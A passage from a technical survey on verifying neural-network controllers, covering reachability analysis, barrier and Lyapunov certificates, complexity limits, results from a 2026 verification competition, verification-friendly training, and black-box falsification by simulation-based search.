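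Other tools link the analyses of the network and the plant differently. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach symbolically combines the linear bounds from CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses symbolic zonotopes to preserve linear dependencies between the network and the plant. *POLAR* carries polynomials with interval remainders through the network, so the controller and the plant share one representation.

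An older tool, Verisig, models the network as part of the plant. The sigmoid function σ satisfies the differential equation σ' = σ(1 − σ), so a tool for differential equations can treat a sigmoid neuron like a physical process. Manganaris and colleagues report that early methods of this kind often had large over-approximation errors.

### Splitting the initial set

A narrower set of states usually gives a tighter bound. Fewer neurons can switch between on and off within the set, the lines fit the activation functions better, and the Taylor remainders shrink. CROWN-Reach therefore uses branch-and-bound, which splits the set when the bound is too loose and analyses the pieces separately. Proving the requirement for every piece proves it for the whole set. The tool can set aside the pieces for which it has proved the requirement and split only the others.

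How well splitting works depends on the bounding method. In the example, interval arithmetic on a piece of width w gives x⁺ in [−w, w]. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 20 pieces, and the next period would need splitting again. With linear relaxation, two pieces are enough if the cut is at zero.

A tool that halves the set may miss the best place to cut. If x starts in [−1, 2], the first cut is at 0.5. Linear relaxation is then exact on [0.5, 2] but gives [−1/3, 1/3] on [−1, 0.5], where both neurons can still switch. Each further halving confines the error to a smaller piece around zero.

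The number of pieces can rise quickly with more state variables. Dividing each of the docking benchmark's four coordinates into 20 would make 160,000 pieces, and each would have to go through all 40 control periods. Splitting only where the proof fails, and only along the coordinates that contribute most to the error, can avoid much of this work.

### Safe, unsafe or unknown

After enclosing the motion, the tool checks the result against the requirement. If the requirement is to always avoid the unsafe set, no enclosure may overlap that set. In the docking benchmark, the tool computes a lower bound on 0.2 + 2n × distance − speed over every enclosure and checks that it is at least zero.

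The starting margin of about 0.007 metres per second leaves little room for error. Suppose the deputy starts at the corner (70, 70), moving outwards at full starting speed, and the network commands no thrust. If the computed bounds allow an outward thrust of 0.1 newtons along each axis, the computed speed can exceed the limit within one second, and the proof fails.

To verify that a system eventually reaches the goal, Schilling and colleagues check whether the whole enclosure lies inside the goal at a single time. This test is stricter than the requirement, since different runs may reach the goal at different times. Splitting helps here too, because each piece can have its own arrival time.

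Manganaris and colleagues describe a way to check more complicated STL requirements. Hashemi and colleagues (2023) build a network that takes the initial state and outputs the robustness value of the resulting run. ReLU neurons can compute the minima and maxima in the robustness rules, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). A tool for verifying networks then checks whether any initial state gives a negative output.

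The answer "safe" is sound, meaning that it is never wrong about the model analysed. This follows by induction. At the start, the enclosure contains the true initial set. If it contains the reachable set at one step, then moving every state in it forward covers the reachable set at the next step, and the tool only adds states to that result. The enclosure therefore contains the reachable set at every step, so if it never touches the unsafe set, no run enters the unsafe set. The program must also round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that rounding errors cannot remove a reachable state.

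If the enclosure touches the unsafe set, the overlap may contain only states that no run reaches. If x must stay within [−1.5, 1.5] in the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after one period, so the answer is "unknown", although the true state is zero. Linear relaxation proves the same requirement. Xie and Alanwar changed only the type of polynomial in their method and proved requirements that the Taylor version had left unknown. As they say, "unknown" does not indicate whether the system is safe.

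A tool has to find a real violation to answer "unsafe". CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. JuliaReach, which implements Schilling and colleagues' algorithm, also chooses a single initial state and encloses the run from it. If the enclosure lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some time, the true run must also be in the unsafe set at that time.

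### Working backwards

A tool can also start from the unsafe set and compute which states could lead to it. If none of them is in the initial set, the system is safe. The result shows which other starting states are safe, whereas a forward analysis covers only the initial set.

When disturbances such as wind affect a system, verification has to distinguish states that may reach a set from states that must reach it. For safety, Akinwande and colleagues use the states that may reach the unsafe set, because a single gust can be enough to cause a violation. For the goal, they use the states that must reach it whatever the disturbance. Both sets are approximations. The first may include some safe states but must not omit any dangerous ones, while the second may omit some states that are guaranteed to reach the goal but must not include any that could miss it.

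Going backwards through a network is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. A ReLU neuron, for example, returns zero for every negative input. Akinwande and colleagues' algorithm, FaBRIC, combines forward and backward analysis so that neither has to cover the whole run. If every state after ten forward steps lies in a set that must reach the goal in ten more, FaBRIC has proved a 20-step requirement without following the sets forward for all 20 steps.

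Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats the problem as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. The traditional version computes a value at every point on a grid of states, and its sign shows which side can win from there. A grid with 100 points along each of four coordinates already has 100 million points.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis normally stops at a chosen time, but a certificate can prove properties that hold at all later times. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state, and this number changes along every run in a way that rules out a violation.

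A barrier certificate B proves that the system never enters the unsafe set. In discrete time, it has to meet these conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

Every run begins with B at or below zero, and no step can take it above zero, so no run reaches an unsafe state. For a continuous plant, the tool must also show that B can't rise above zero between readings.

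The requirement itself is often not a good barrier. A car that can no longer brake in time still has a positive distance d to the obstacle, so d > 0 at one reading doesn't ensure d > 0 at the next. If v is the car's speed and b its full braking rate, a better choice is

B = v²/(2b) − d

which is the stopping distance minus the distance left. At 20 metres per second with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the obstacle, B is −5. At 20 metres it is +5, and the crash is unavoidable. Under full braking, the stopping distance and the distance left shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A controller that brakes fully before B rises above zero therefore never hits the obstacle. If the controller reads the state only every 0.1 seconds, it has to start braking early enough to allow for the delay.

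A Lyapunov function V proves convergence to a target state, such as zero. V must be continuous, zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step until the state reaches the target. For the controller u = −x/2, V(x) = x² works, because V(x⁺) = x²/4. If the decrease holds only in some region, the proof applies only to runs that stay there. The usual solution is to find a c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the region. A run that starts with V(x) ≤ c can't leave, because V never rises.

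Checking a certificate for a neural controller still requires bounding the network's output, but only over one control period. In the two-neuron example, linear relaxation showed that every state in [−1, 1] moves into [−1/2, 1/2]. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 is therefore a barrier if the initial states lie in [−1, 1] and the unsafe states lie outside it. Analyzing one period proves safety for an unlimited number of periods, and errors can't build up from one period to the next. Interval arithmetic can't confirm the same barrier because it only bounds the next state within [−2, 2].

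Certificates cover fewer kinds of requirement than STL does, mainly staying within a safe region and converging to a target. They can also be hard to find, because the form of B or V can't be read from the equations and a tool may have to search a large family of functions.

### How a learned certificate is checked

Many researchers now train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training penalises this network at each sampled state where it breaks one of the certificate's conditions. Manganaris and colleagues note that the result may still be invalid, because the network may be unable to represent a valid certificate or may meet the conditions at the sampled states but break them between those states.

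A separate program therefore has to check the trained certificate for all states in the region. This program is often an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. For a Lyapunov function, the solver looks for a state x away from the target with V(x⁺) ≥ V(x). If it proves that no such state exists, the decrease condition holds. If it finds one, the training program adds that state to the samples and trains again.

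The procedure is easy to follow for a closed loop with two state variables:

x⁺ = x/2 + y

y⁺ = y/2

Suppose the first candidate is V = x² + y², and the samples are (1, 0) and (1, −1). V decreases at both. The checker finds a counterexample at (0, 1), where V rises from 1 to 1.25. A second candidate, V = x² + 1.5y², decreases at all three of these states, but the checker finds another counterexample at (2, 3), where V rises from 17.5 to 19.375. The third candidate is V = x² + 4y². Its decrease in one step is

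V(x, y) − V(x⁺, y⁺) = x²/2 + (x/2 − y)² + y²

which is positive unless x and y are both zero. This proves convergence from every initial state. The samples only guided the search, and the proof rests entirely on the final check.

The check is harder for neural networks, particularly near the target, where the decrease shrinks to zero and even a slightly loose bound cannot show that it is positive. A checker can leave out a small region around the target, but the proof then shows only that every run reaches that region, unless a separate argument covers what happens inside it.

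Training a certificate does not require an explicit model of the system, because it can use states recorded from a simulator. Manganaris and colleagues list this among the advantages of certificates in general, but it does not extend to the solver, which has to determine x⁺ for every x in the region and so needs the plant's equations and the controller's weights, or proven bounds on both. If training and checking never produce a valid certificate, the controller may still be safe, because the search may have used too narrow a family of functions or stopped too early.

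## Where white-box verification of neural controllers stops

When a verification tool returns "unknown", its bounds may have been too loose, and a better tool might succeed. Two theorems describe other limits that apply to every tool. Both concern the worst case, so they don't show how often tools fail on real controllers. The best evidence on that comes from the 2026 competition.

### Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete

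When linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs of a ReLU network, deciding whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete, according to a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that Sasaki and colleagues cite. A program can quickly check a proposed input by running the network. But a method that always settled the question quickly would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

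One of those problems is the logic puzzle 3-SAT. The player has to make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where a typical condition is "a or not b or c". A ReLU network can encode the puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

is 0 if b is true while a and c are false, which is the only way to break the condition, and 1 otherwise. The network's inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the encoding also has to exclude the values in between. It does this with x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A tool that could always tell whether some input gives 1 for every condition and 0 for every variable could therefore tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

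Despite the theorem, a particular controller may still be easy to verify. Over a narrow set of states, most of its neurons may stay on or stay off, which leaves few cases to check. The theorem also covers only methods that always give an exact answer. It does not apply to CROWN, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network but whose bounds may be too loose to settle the question.

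The theorem is also no reason to prefer testing to proof. It is about whether a counterexample exists, so a black-box search that always found one quickly when one existed would solve the puzzles too.

### Reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. A plant with a digital controller is an example, because the command jumps at the start of each control period. Reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, which means no program can take an arbitrary hybrid system and always determine in finite time whether any run reaches the unsafe set.

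No tool can always decide whether a hybrid system reaches a given mode, because a hybrid system can act as a computer. A state variable can store a whole number n as the value 1/2ⁿ. Halving the variable adds one to n, doubling it subtracts one, and n is zero exactly when the variable equals 1. Two such counters, with a mode for each line of a program, are enough to run any computation. If a tool could always decide whether the system reaches the mode for "stop", it could decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

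This argument depends on unlimited time and exact numbers, but the competition's requirements all end within 40 seconds. If the plant is linear and moves in discrete steps, a ReLU controller and its plant over a fixed number of control periods are equivalent to one large ReLU network. The question is then decidable again, though the problem may still be large. The docking benchmark lasts 40 periods, so a tool has to bound the 512-neuron network 40 times, or 20,480 neurons in all.

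The undecidability theorem shows only that no method works for every system. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, even over unlimited time, as with the barrier certificate for the two-neuron controller. The theorem doesn't explain why tools prove one small controller safe in seconds and fail on another of about the same size.

### What the tools proved in 2026

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The competition had 12 benchmarks, and the organisers ran the tools on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. No controller had more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, and none sent more than 6 commands to the plant. Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as "fairly simple" and would like to see larger ones. The community chose the benchmarks in an online forum, so these sizes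 reflect what it agreed to try, and some of the tools might handle larger networks.

The tools did well on controllers of this size. In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the follower has to keep a gap of 10 metres plus 1.4 times its speed. All four tools proved that the controller does this, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took 3 to 8 seconds to prove that a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons keeps a rotating body with six state variables out of an unsafe set. They took 2 to 7 seconds to find a violation in an airplane model with 12 state variables.

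Only five of the 68 entries in the four tables of results are "unknown", but the tables overstate the success rate because they leave out some failures. For example, JuliaReach could not verify one of the navigation controllers, and its table has no entry for that controller.

Some of the proofs also cover only part of a benchmark's requirement. In the aircraft collision benchmark, a set of networks advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose. The organisers let tools that could not handle all the choices assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the worst. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe with the middle acceleration and found a violation with the worst.

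The harder benchmarks show where the tools begin to fail:

| Benchmark | State variables | Control periods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it within 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s; JuliaReach returned "unknown" |
| Docking | 4 | 40 | CORA and JuliaReach returned "unknown" |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | CORA proved it for a smaller initial set; CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" |

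Neither the number of state variables nor the number of periods predicts the result. The quadrotor has three times as many state variables as the docking spacecraft, yet two tools proved its requirement.

### The cost of splitting

The quadrotor has to reach a given altitude and stay near it. Each of its six position and velocity coordinates starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach divided this initial set into 1,024 subsets and took almost 58 minutes, even though it analysed them in parallel. CORA took 33 seconds. Both tools enclose the same motion, so most of the 58 minutes came from the way CROWN-Reach represents and splits sets, not from the controller itself.

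JuliaReach could not prove the full benchmark. It succeeded when its developers narrowed each of the six ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. That analysis took about ten seconds, so covering the original set with boxes of the same size would take about 300,000 years on one server. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, but splitting alone can't make up for loose bounds in six dimensions.

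With fewer dimensions, splitting can be worth the extra computation. For a double pendulum with four state variables, CORA returned "unknown", but CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds using 225 subsets. JuliaReach found one in 14 minutes using 72 subsets, down from 40 minutes for the same proof in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues attribute most of the change between the two years to faster software and report that the lists of proved, violated and unknown cases are essentially the same.

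### Docking and CartPole

In the docking benchmark, CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds and JuliaReach after about 7, although the simulations looked safe. The other two tools reported no result. Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition, rather than the plant and the controller, which they consider relatively simple. The speed and the distance in the requirement are both square roots of sums of squares, so a tool that works with linear bounds has to approximate them as well.

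The nonlinear speed limit can't be the whole explanation. CORA's developers report that the reachable set "explodes over time". A tool computes this set from the plant and the network before comparing it with the requirement, so a linear speed limit would not have stopped the set from growing.

JuliaReach did prove the nonlinear requirement after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, to ±0.14 metres per second. This cut the volume of the initial set to a quarter and raised the smallest starting margin from about 0.007 to about 0.205 metres per second. The square roots did not prevent that proof, so the failure on the full benchmark probably comes from the very thin margin and from bounds that grow over 40 periods.

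CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole by moving back and forth, also has only four state variables. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement runs for ten seconds, so a tool has to follow 500 control periods. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent steps may loosen the bounds. If the error compounded at 1 per cent per period, a bound would be about 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 periods, and about 145 times after 500.

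The CartPole requirement is also strict. The cart may start up to 0.1 metres from the middle of its rail, but between the eighth and tenth seconds it must stay within a millimetre of the middle. The computed set therefore has to shrink a hundredfold in cart position. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after its developers cut each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the initial set's volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on a task listed in its table as "Balancing", which is evidently the same one.

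### Networks without a plant

Tools can verify much larger networks when there is no plant. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest for such tools. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical problem is to determine whether an image classifier gives the right label for every image within a small distance of a given one. Seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that guessed would soon score lower than one that reported "unknown" when it couldn't decide.

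The winner, α,β-CROWN, is the network verifier on which CROWN-Reach builds. It supports image classifiers and transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The two tools use much the same bounding method, but α,β-CROWN only has to bound each network once. In a closed loop, loose bounds on the command loosen the bounds on the next state, which CROWN-Reach then has to pass through the network again.

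A proof about a network alone also leaves out the plant, so it can't show that the closed loop is safe. Certificates make it possible to use these tools on closed loops, because checking a certificate only requires bounds over a single control period, but someone has to find a valid one first. The developers of α,β-CROWN told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique for discarding parts of the problem can cut the time to verify neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

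### What reinforcement learning changes

A verification tool analyzes a controller's weights regardless of how they were trained, so a given network is equally hard to bound whether it came from reinforcement learning or from imitating another controller. Several of the competition's networks were trained by imitation, and Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only for the docking and navigation benchmarks. Two benchmarks are limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

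Training can still affect how hard a network is to verify. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the outcomes of single runs, so a policy whose runs end well can earn a high reward even if its commands differ sharply between neighbouring states. Those differences widen every set that a verification tool passes through the network. Networks that imitate a smooth control law may have less of this problem, but the competition has no benchmark with one controller of each kind, so its results don't show whether they do.

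The choice of plant causes a more definite problem. Researchers often train policies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots with joints and contacts. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* that existing tools do not support such complex dynamics. For these systems, they can attack a policy to see how badly it performs, but cannot compute a guaranteed lower bound on its performance.

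### Training a policy that tools can verify

The main reply to these difficulties is that engineers can train a policy to be easier to verify. The navigation benchmark tests this with two policies for the same simulated robot. The robot starts in a small square, must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and must then be in a goal region. One policy was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other with the method of Wendl and colleagues, which trains on sets of states.

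| Tool | Standard policy | Policy trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 subsets | 22 s, 25 subsets |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 33 s, 225 subsets |

The advantage appears in tools that compute bounds in different ways. CROWN-Reach also needed far fewer subsets for the set-trained policy, and JuliaReach proved only that policy. These results matter because CORA might be expected to benefit most, since training used zonotopes and ran in CORA, whose developers include several of the paper's authors. In a similar comparison of their own on a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues also ran NNV, which verified only the set-trained policy, in about 32 minutes.

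Their method extends an algorithm that trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the future reward. At each step, it does the following:

1. It replaces the observed state with a small box of states around it.
2. It passes the box through the actor, which gives a zonotope containing every action the actor could choose for those states.
3. It carries out the action at the centre of the zonotope and records the reward.
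4. It adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate for the central action, and to shrink the zonotope.

The penalty in the last step is proportional to the logarithm of the zonotope's width. One version of the method applies a similar penalty to the critic's output.

A one-variable example shows how the penalty makes a controller less sensitive to observation errors but slower. The plant is x⁺ = x + u, the controller is u = −kx, and the observed state can be wrong by up to ε. The possible commands then span a width of 2kε, so the penalty favors a smaller k. With k = 1, the state reaches zero in one period if the observation is exact, but an error of ε moves the next state by ε. With k = 1/2, the same error moves the next state by only ε/2, but the state takes many periods to get close to zero.

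Wendl and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. They could verify their set-trained policies for observation errors up to nine times as large as those for other methods. But the variant that penalises only the actor's output was more cautious, and could do worse than ordinary training when observation errors were small or absent. On a quadrotor that moves only up and down, it reached the target height more slowly. The designer controls how much performance to give up by setting the strength of the penalty.

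That variant took modestly longer to train, at 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4 for ten rounds on the navigation task. The version that also penalises the critic's output took 12.4 seconds. Training against individual worst-case inputs, a common way to make policies robust, was faster but did not improve the performance that CORA could guarantee. Those policies resisted the attacks they had trained on, but their training did not keep the bounds tight for all other inputs.

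Researchers have used verifiers during training since at least 2021. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) computes a reachable set for the current controller during learning, and *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) adjusts the weights during training so that the network stays within a family of safe controllers. Recent work uses faster bounding methods. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that, for a quadrotor, including the verifier's bounds in the training objective can produce a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

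The method of Wendl and colleagues penalises the spread of actions at a single time step, but the docking and CartPole proofs failed over many steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) penalises the size of the reachable set over several steps and lengthens the horizon as training goes on. Its algorithm trains a neural model of the plant, but can be adapted to controllers. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller together with a certificate, then uses α,β-CROWN to look for the largest region in which the certificate holds. Either approach might help with a case like docking, but the competition's results can't show whether it would, because the only docking controller there had ordinary training.

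Designers can also change the network's architecture. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. Such a polynomial always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, so a tool can read each neuron's bounds directly from them. Earlier work had used this property to bound the outputs of networks with millions of parameters in a few seconds. *BernBRS* works backwards from a set of outputs to the inputs that could produce them, and applies this method to Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot in MuJoCo.

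This system is much more complex than any in the competition, but their guarantee covers only an approximation of it. They replace the simulated robot's motion with a linear approximation, merge that with the controller into a single network, and prove the guarantee for the merged network. They rely on experiments to show how closely this network matches the simulator.

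## How black-box falsification works

Albool and Shoukry had to approximate the simulated robot because their method needs a model it can analyze. Black-box falsification works on the simulator itself. It needs a requirement, a range for each input and an algorithm that chooses which input values to simulate next.

### The loop

Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the standard procedure:

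1. The search algorithm picks a list of numbers within the allowed ranges.
2. An input generator turns the list into signals, such as throttle and brake over time.
3. The simulator runs the system on these signals and records the outputs.
4. A monitoring program computes the robustness value of the run.
5. If the value is negative, the loop stops and returns the input as a counterexample. Otherwise, the search algorithm uses the value to pick the next list, until the simulation budget runs out.

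The car with the automatic transmission must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. In this example, it has a slightly stronger engine to keep the numbers round. In the first run the car peaks at 112, so the robustness value is 120 − 112 = 8. The algorithm tries more throttle, and the second run peaks at 117, for a value of 3. Because the extra throttle lowered the value, the algorithm adds more. The third run peaks at 121, for a value of −1, so the loop stops.

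### From a signal to a list of numbers

The simplest input generator divides the run into k equal segments and holds each of the m inputs constant within a segment. An input signal is then a list of k × m numbers (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025, *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*). If the initial state can vary, the list also includes its coordinates. For the car, which has two inputs, four five-second segments give eight numbers, and 20 one-second segments give 40.

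The length of the list is the dimension of the search, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with it. If each number could take only three values, a list of eight would allow 6,561 inputs and a list of 40 would allow about 12 billion billion.

Longer segments mean fewer parameters but exclude some inputs. A search with five-second segments, for example, cannot include a driver lifting off the throttle for one second. A sine wave needs only an amplitude and a frequency, however long the run lasts, but it cannot represent a single tap on the brake. Ramezani describes this as a trade-off, because optimisers work less well with many dimensions but the signals must be varied enough to cause the violation.

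A generator can also be too permissive. Ramezani notes that a search may return violations that engineers consider impossible or irrelevant. The transmission benchmark, for example, allows full throttle and full brake at the same time.

### Flat regions

The robustness value can guide the search only if it changes when the input does. Ramezani shows a case where it doesn't, using a car whose adaptive cruise control must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The input is the acceleration of the car ahead, described by two numbers. The first, from 0 to 3, applies for the first 7.5 seconds, and the second, from −3 to 0, applies until the run ends at 30 seconds. Ramezani simulated all 400 combinations on a 20-by-20 grid. In one corner of the grid, where the car ahead accelerates hard and then brakes gently or not at all, every run had the same robustness value, so a search that starts there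 can't use the value to choose a direction.

Taking a minimum is one cause of flat regions. The value of "always" is the smallest margin in the window, so an input that improves the margin at every moment except that one leaves the value unchanged. Discrete signals also cause flat regions. A gear is either engaged or not, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the robustness values of the gear requirements stay at fixed levels such as 0.5. An input that almost causes a forbidden gear change then scores the same as one that comes nowhere near causing it.

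A different formula for the robustness value can help with minima. Under the additive rule that Ramezani tests, two positive margins s and z combine to 1/(1/s + 1/z), so margins of 8 and 3 give about 2.2. If a new input lowers the 8 to 4, the smallest margin is still 3. The additive value, however, falls to about 1.7, so progress is visible in the value that the search uses.

The additive rule agrees with the usual one on which runs violate the requirement, but it can rank the safe runs differently. For example, it scores a run with margins of 4 and 4 at 2, and a run with margins of 8 and 3 at 2.2. The first run gets the lower score, although the second came closer to a violation. Ramezani finds that the best rule depends on the system and the requirement, and proposes using several rules during one search.

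### Signals on different scales

Some requirements combine signals on very different scales. For example, one transmission requirement says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. To violate it, the car has to exceed 35 in those four seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 for all 30. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness value is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first four seconds.

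Consider two runs that both rev slightly too high:

| | Peak engine speed | Peak speed, first 4 s | Robustness value | Each margin divided by its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3,200 | 20 | larger of 200 and 15 = 200 | larger of 0.07 and 0.43 = 0.43 |
| Run B | 3,200 | 34 | larger of 200 and 1 = 200 | larger of 0.07 and 0.03 = 0.07 |

Run B almost reaches the speed it needs, but the robustness value does not reflect this because the engine speed has larger numbers and masks the car's speed. This is called the scale problem, and dividing each margin by its limit solves it here. Corso and colleagues point out that rescaling generally requires the range of each signal, which the tester may not know in advance. They also describe a method that scores each signal separately and uses a bandit algorithm to decide which score to lower next. A bandit algorithm tries several options and increasingly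 returns to those that have worked.

The tool ForeSee avoids comparing the signals. Khandait and colleagues describe how, when a formula joins several parts, ForeSee selects one part to score with a robustness value and checks only whether the others are true or false. In the example, it could focus on either lowering the engine speed or raising the car's speed.

To find which selection works, ForeSee treats the selections as branches of a tree and applies Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more simulations on branches that have given good results but keeps trying the others. At the end of a branch, a numerical optimiser looks for an input that violates the selected part. Tree search doesn't help with a plain speed limit, which has only one part. For a long formula, the simulation budget must be divided among many branches.

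### Random testing and extreme values

Uniform random testing draws every number independently from its range. It ignores the robustness values, so flat regions and scale don't affect it, and engineers can run as many simulations in parallel as they have computers. It fails when violations are rare. Suppose a car exceeds its limit only if the throttle is above 95 per cent in each of four segments. On average, one random input in 160,000 meets that condition, so a trial of 1,500 simulations has a slightly under 1 per cent chance of including one. In the 2026 competition, random testing never found a violation of the transmission's speed requirement.

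Another method that ignores the robustness values tries only the extremes of each range. With eight numbers there are 256 combinations of extremes, including full throttle with no brake, and with 40 numbers there are about a trillion. This method cannot find a violation that needs a throttle of about 35 per cent.

According to Ramezani, extreme inputs often violate requirements. Ramezani's line-search method builds on this. It draws random lines through the input space, prioritizes points at the edges of the ranges, and adds a local search that uses the robustness values.

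### Optimisers that move towards low values

Simulated annealing makes a small random change to one input at a time and simulates the result. If the robustness value falls, it keeps the change. If the value rises by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the algorithm gradually lowers. For a rise from 3 to 5, the probability is 37 per cent at T = 2 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5. Early on, the search can therefore leave an area where every small change raises the value, and later it mostly keeps only changes that lower the value.

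The search gets stuck in such an area if the temperature falls too fast, and wanders almost at random if it falls too slowly. The simulations also have to run one after another, because each starts from the result of the last. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, so it has these weaknesses as well as any that come from its hand-written fitness functions.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks the runs by robustness value, moves the centre of the distribution towards the inputs that gave the best runs, and draws again. It also adapts the shape of the distribution so that related numbers change together. If the best runs have high throttle in both the first and second segments, the distribution stretches in the direction that increases both. ForeSee uses CMA-ES at the end of its branches because its developers found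 that it outperformed other optimisers.

In a flat region, where all runs score the same, the ranking in CMA-ES can't guide the search. The distribution can also contract around one promising area while the violation lies in another. Learning which numbers should vary together takes more runs as the list grows, because the covariance matrix has 36 distinct entries for eight numbers and 820 for 40. The cross-entropy method is a simpler, related method that also fits a distribution to the best runs and draws the next group from it.

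No optimiser is best on every benchmark. Ramezani cites a comparison of four optimisers, including simulated annealing and CMA-ES, in which SNOBFIT performed best overall. SNOBFIT fits simple local models to the results so far.

### Models of the robustness value

Bayesian optimisation makes more use of each simulation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness value of any untested input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The optimiser then simulates the input that looks most useful. Suppose the model predicts 5 for one input, with a standard deviation of 1, and 7 for another, with a standard deviation of 4. The second input is the better choice because it has about a 4 per cent chance of a negative value, compared with less than one in a million for the first.

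Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for the lowest value, but a tester only needs one below zero. Ramezani therefore adapts the rule for choosing inputs to this goal and lets engineers specify that extreme values are promising. ConBO-LS, the version in the 2026 competition, combines all of a system's requirements with "and" and searches for a violation of any of them, so a run aimed at one requirement also provides information about the others.

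The method works best when the input has few dimensions and the robustness value changes smoothly. If the input consists of 40 numbers, a few hundred runs give little information about most of the space. A jump in the robustness value, such as one caused by a gear change, leads to poor predictions from a model that assumes smoothness. ConBO-LS simulates 100 sampled inputs before it uses the model to choose any.

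A decision tree handles jumps better. DTFal, a version of Kundu and colleagues' tool FlexiFal, trains a tree to predict the robustness value from the list of numbers. Each path through the tree is a series of conditions, such as whether the throttle in the first segment is above 80, and ends in a predicted value. DTFal picks a path with a negative prediction or, if there is none, the path whose prediction is closest to zero. The conditions along this path define a region of inputs. DTFal simulates random inputs from this region, adds the results to its data and retrains the tree.

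The region also gives engineers a readable description of the inputs that may cause a violation. But for the competition, DTFal's developers used trial and error to find the smallest initial data set that still led to a violation. On a new system, those trials would require additional simulations.

### Models of the system

A surrogate can also approximate the system itself. ARIsTEO was designed for simulators that take hours per run. It simulates the original system once and fits a surrogate to the result. In the competition, the surrogate computed each output from two earlier outputs and two earlier values of each input. ARIsTEO searches for counterexamples on the surrogate, where simulations take almost no time, and tests any it finds on the original system. If the original system does not violate the requirement, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the surrogate and searches again.

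Each false counterexample wastes one run of the real system. It is worse when the surrogate behaves safely on an input that makes the real system fail, because nothing then leads the search to test that input on the real system. A surrogate as simple as ARIsTEO's may have this problem with sudden gear changes.

NNFal, the other version of FlexiFal, trains a neural network to predict the system's state from the initial state, the input and the time. Gradient-based attacks, and even white-box verification tools, can then search the network for an unsafe state, although the system itself remains a black box. The drawback is that training takes a lot of data and time. For the transmission, Kundu and colleagues used ten million data points, and training took four hours.

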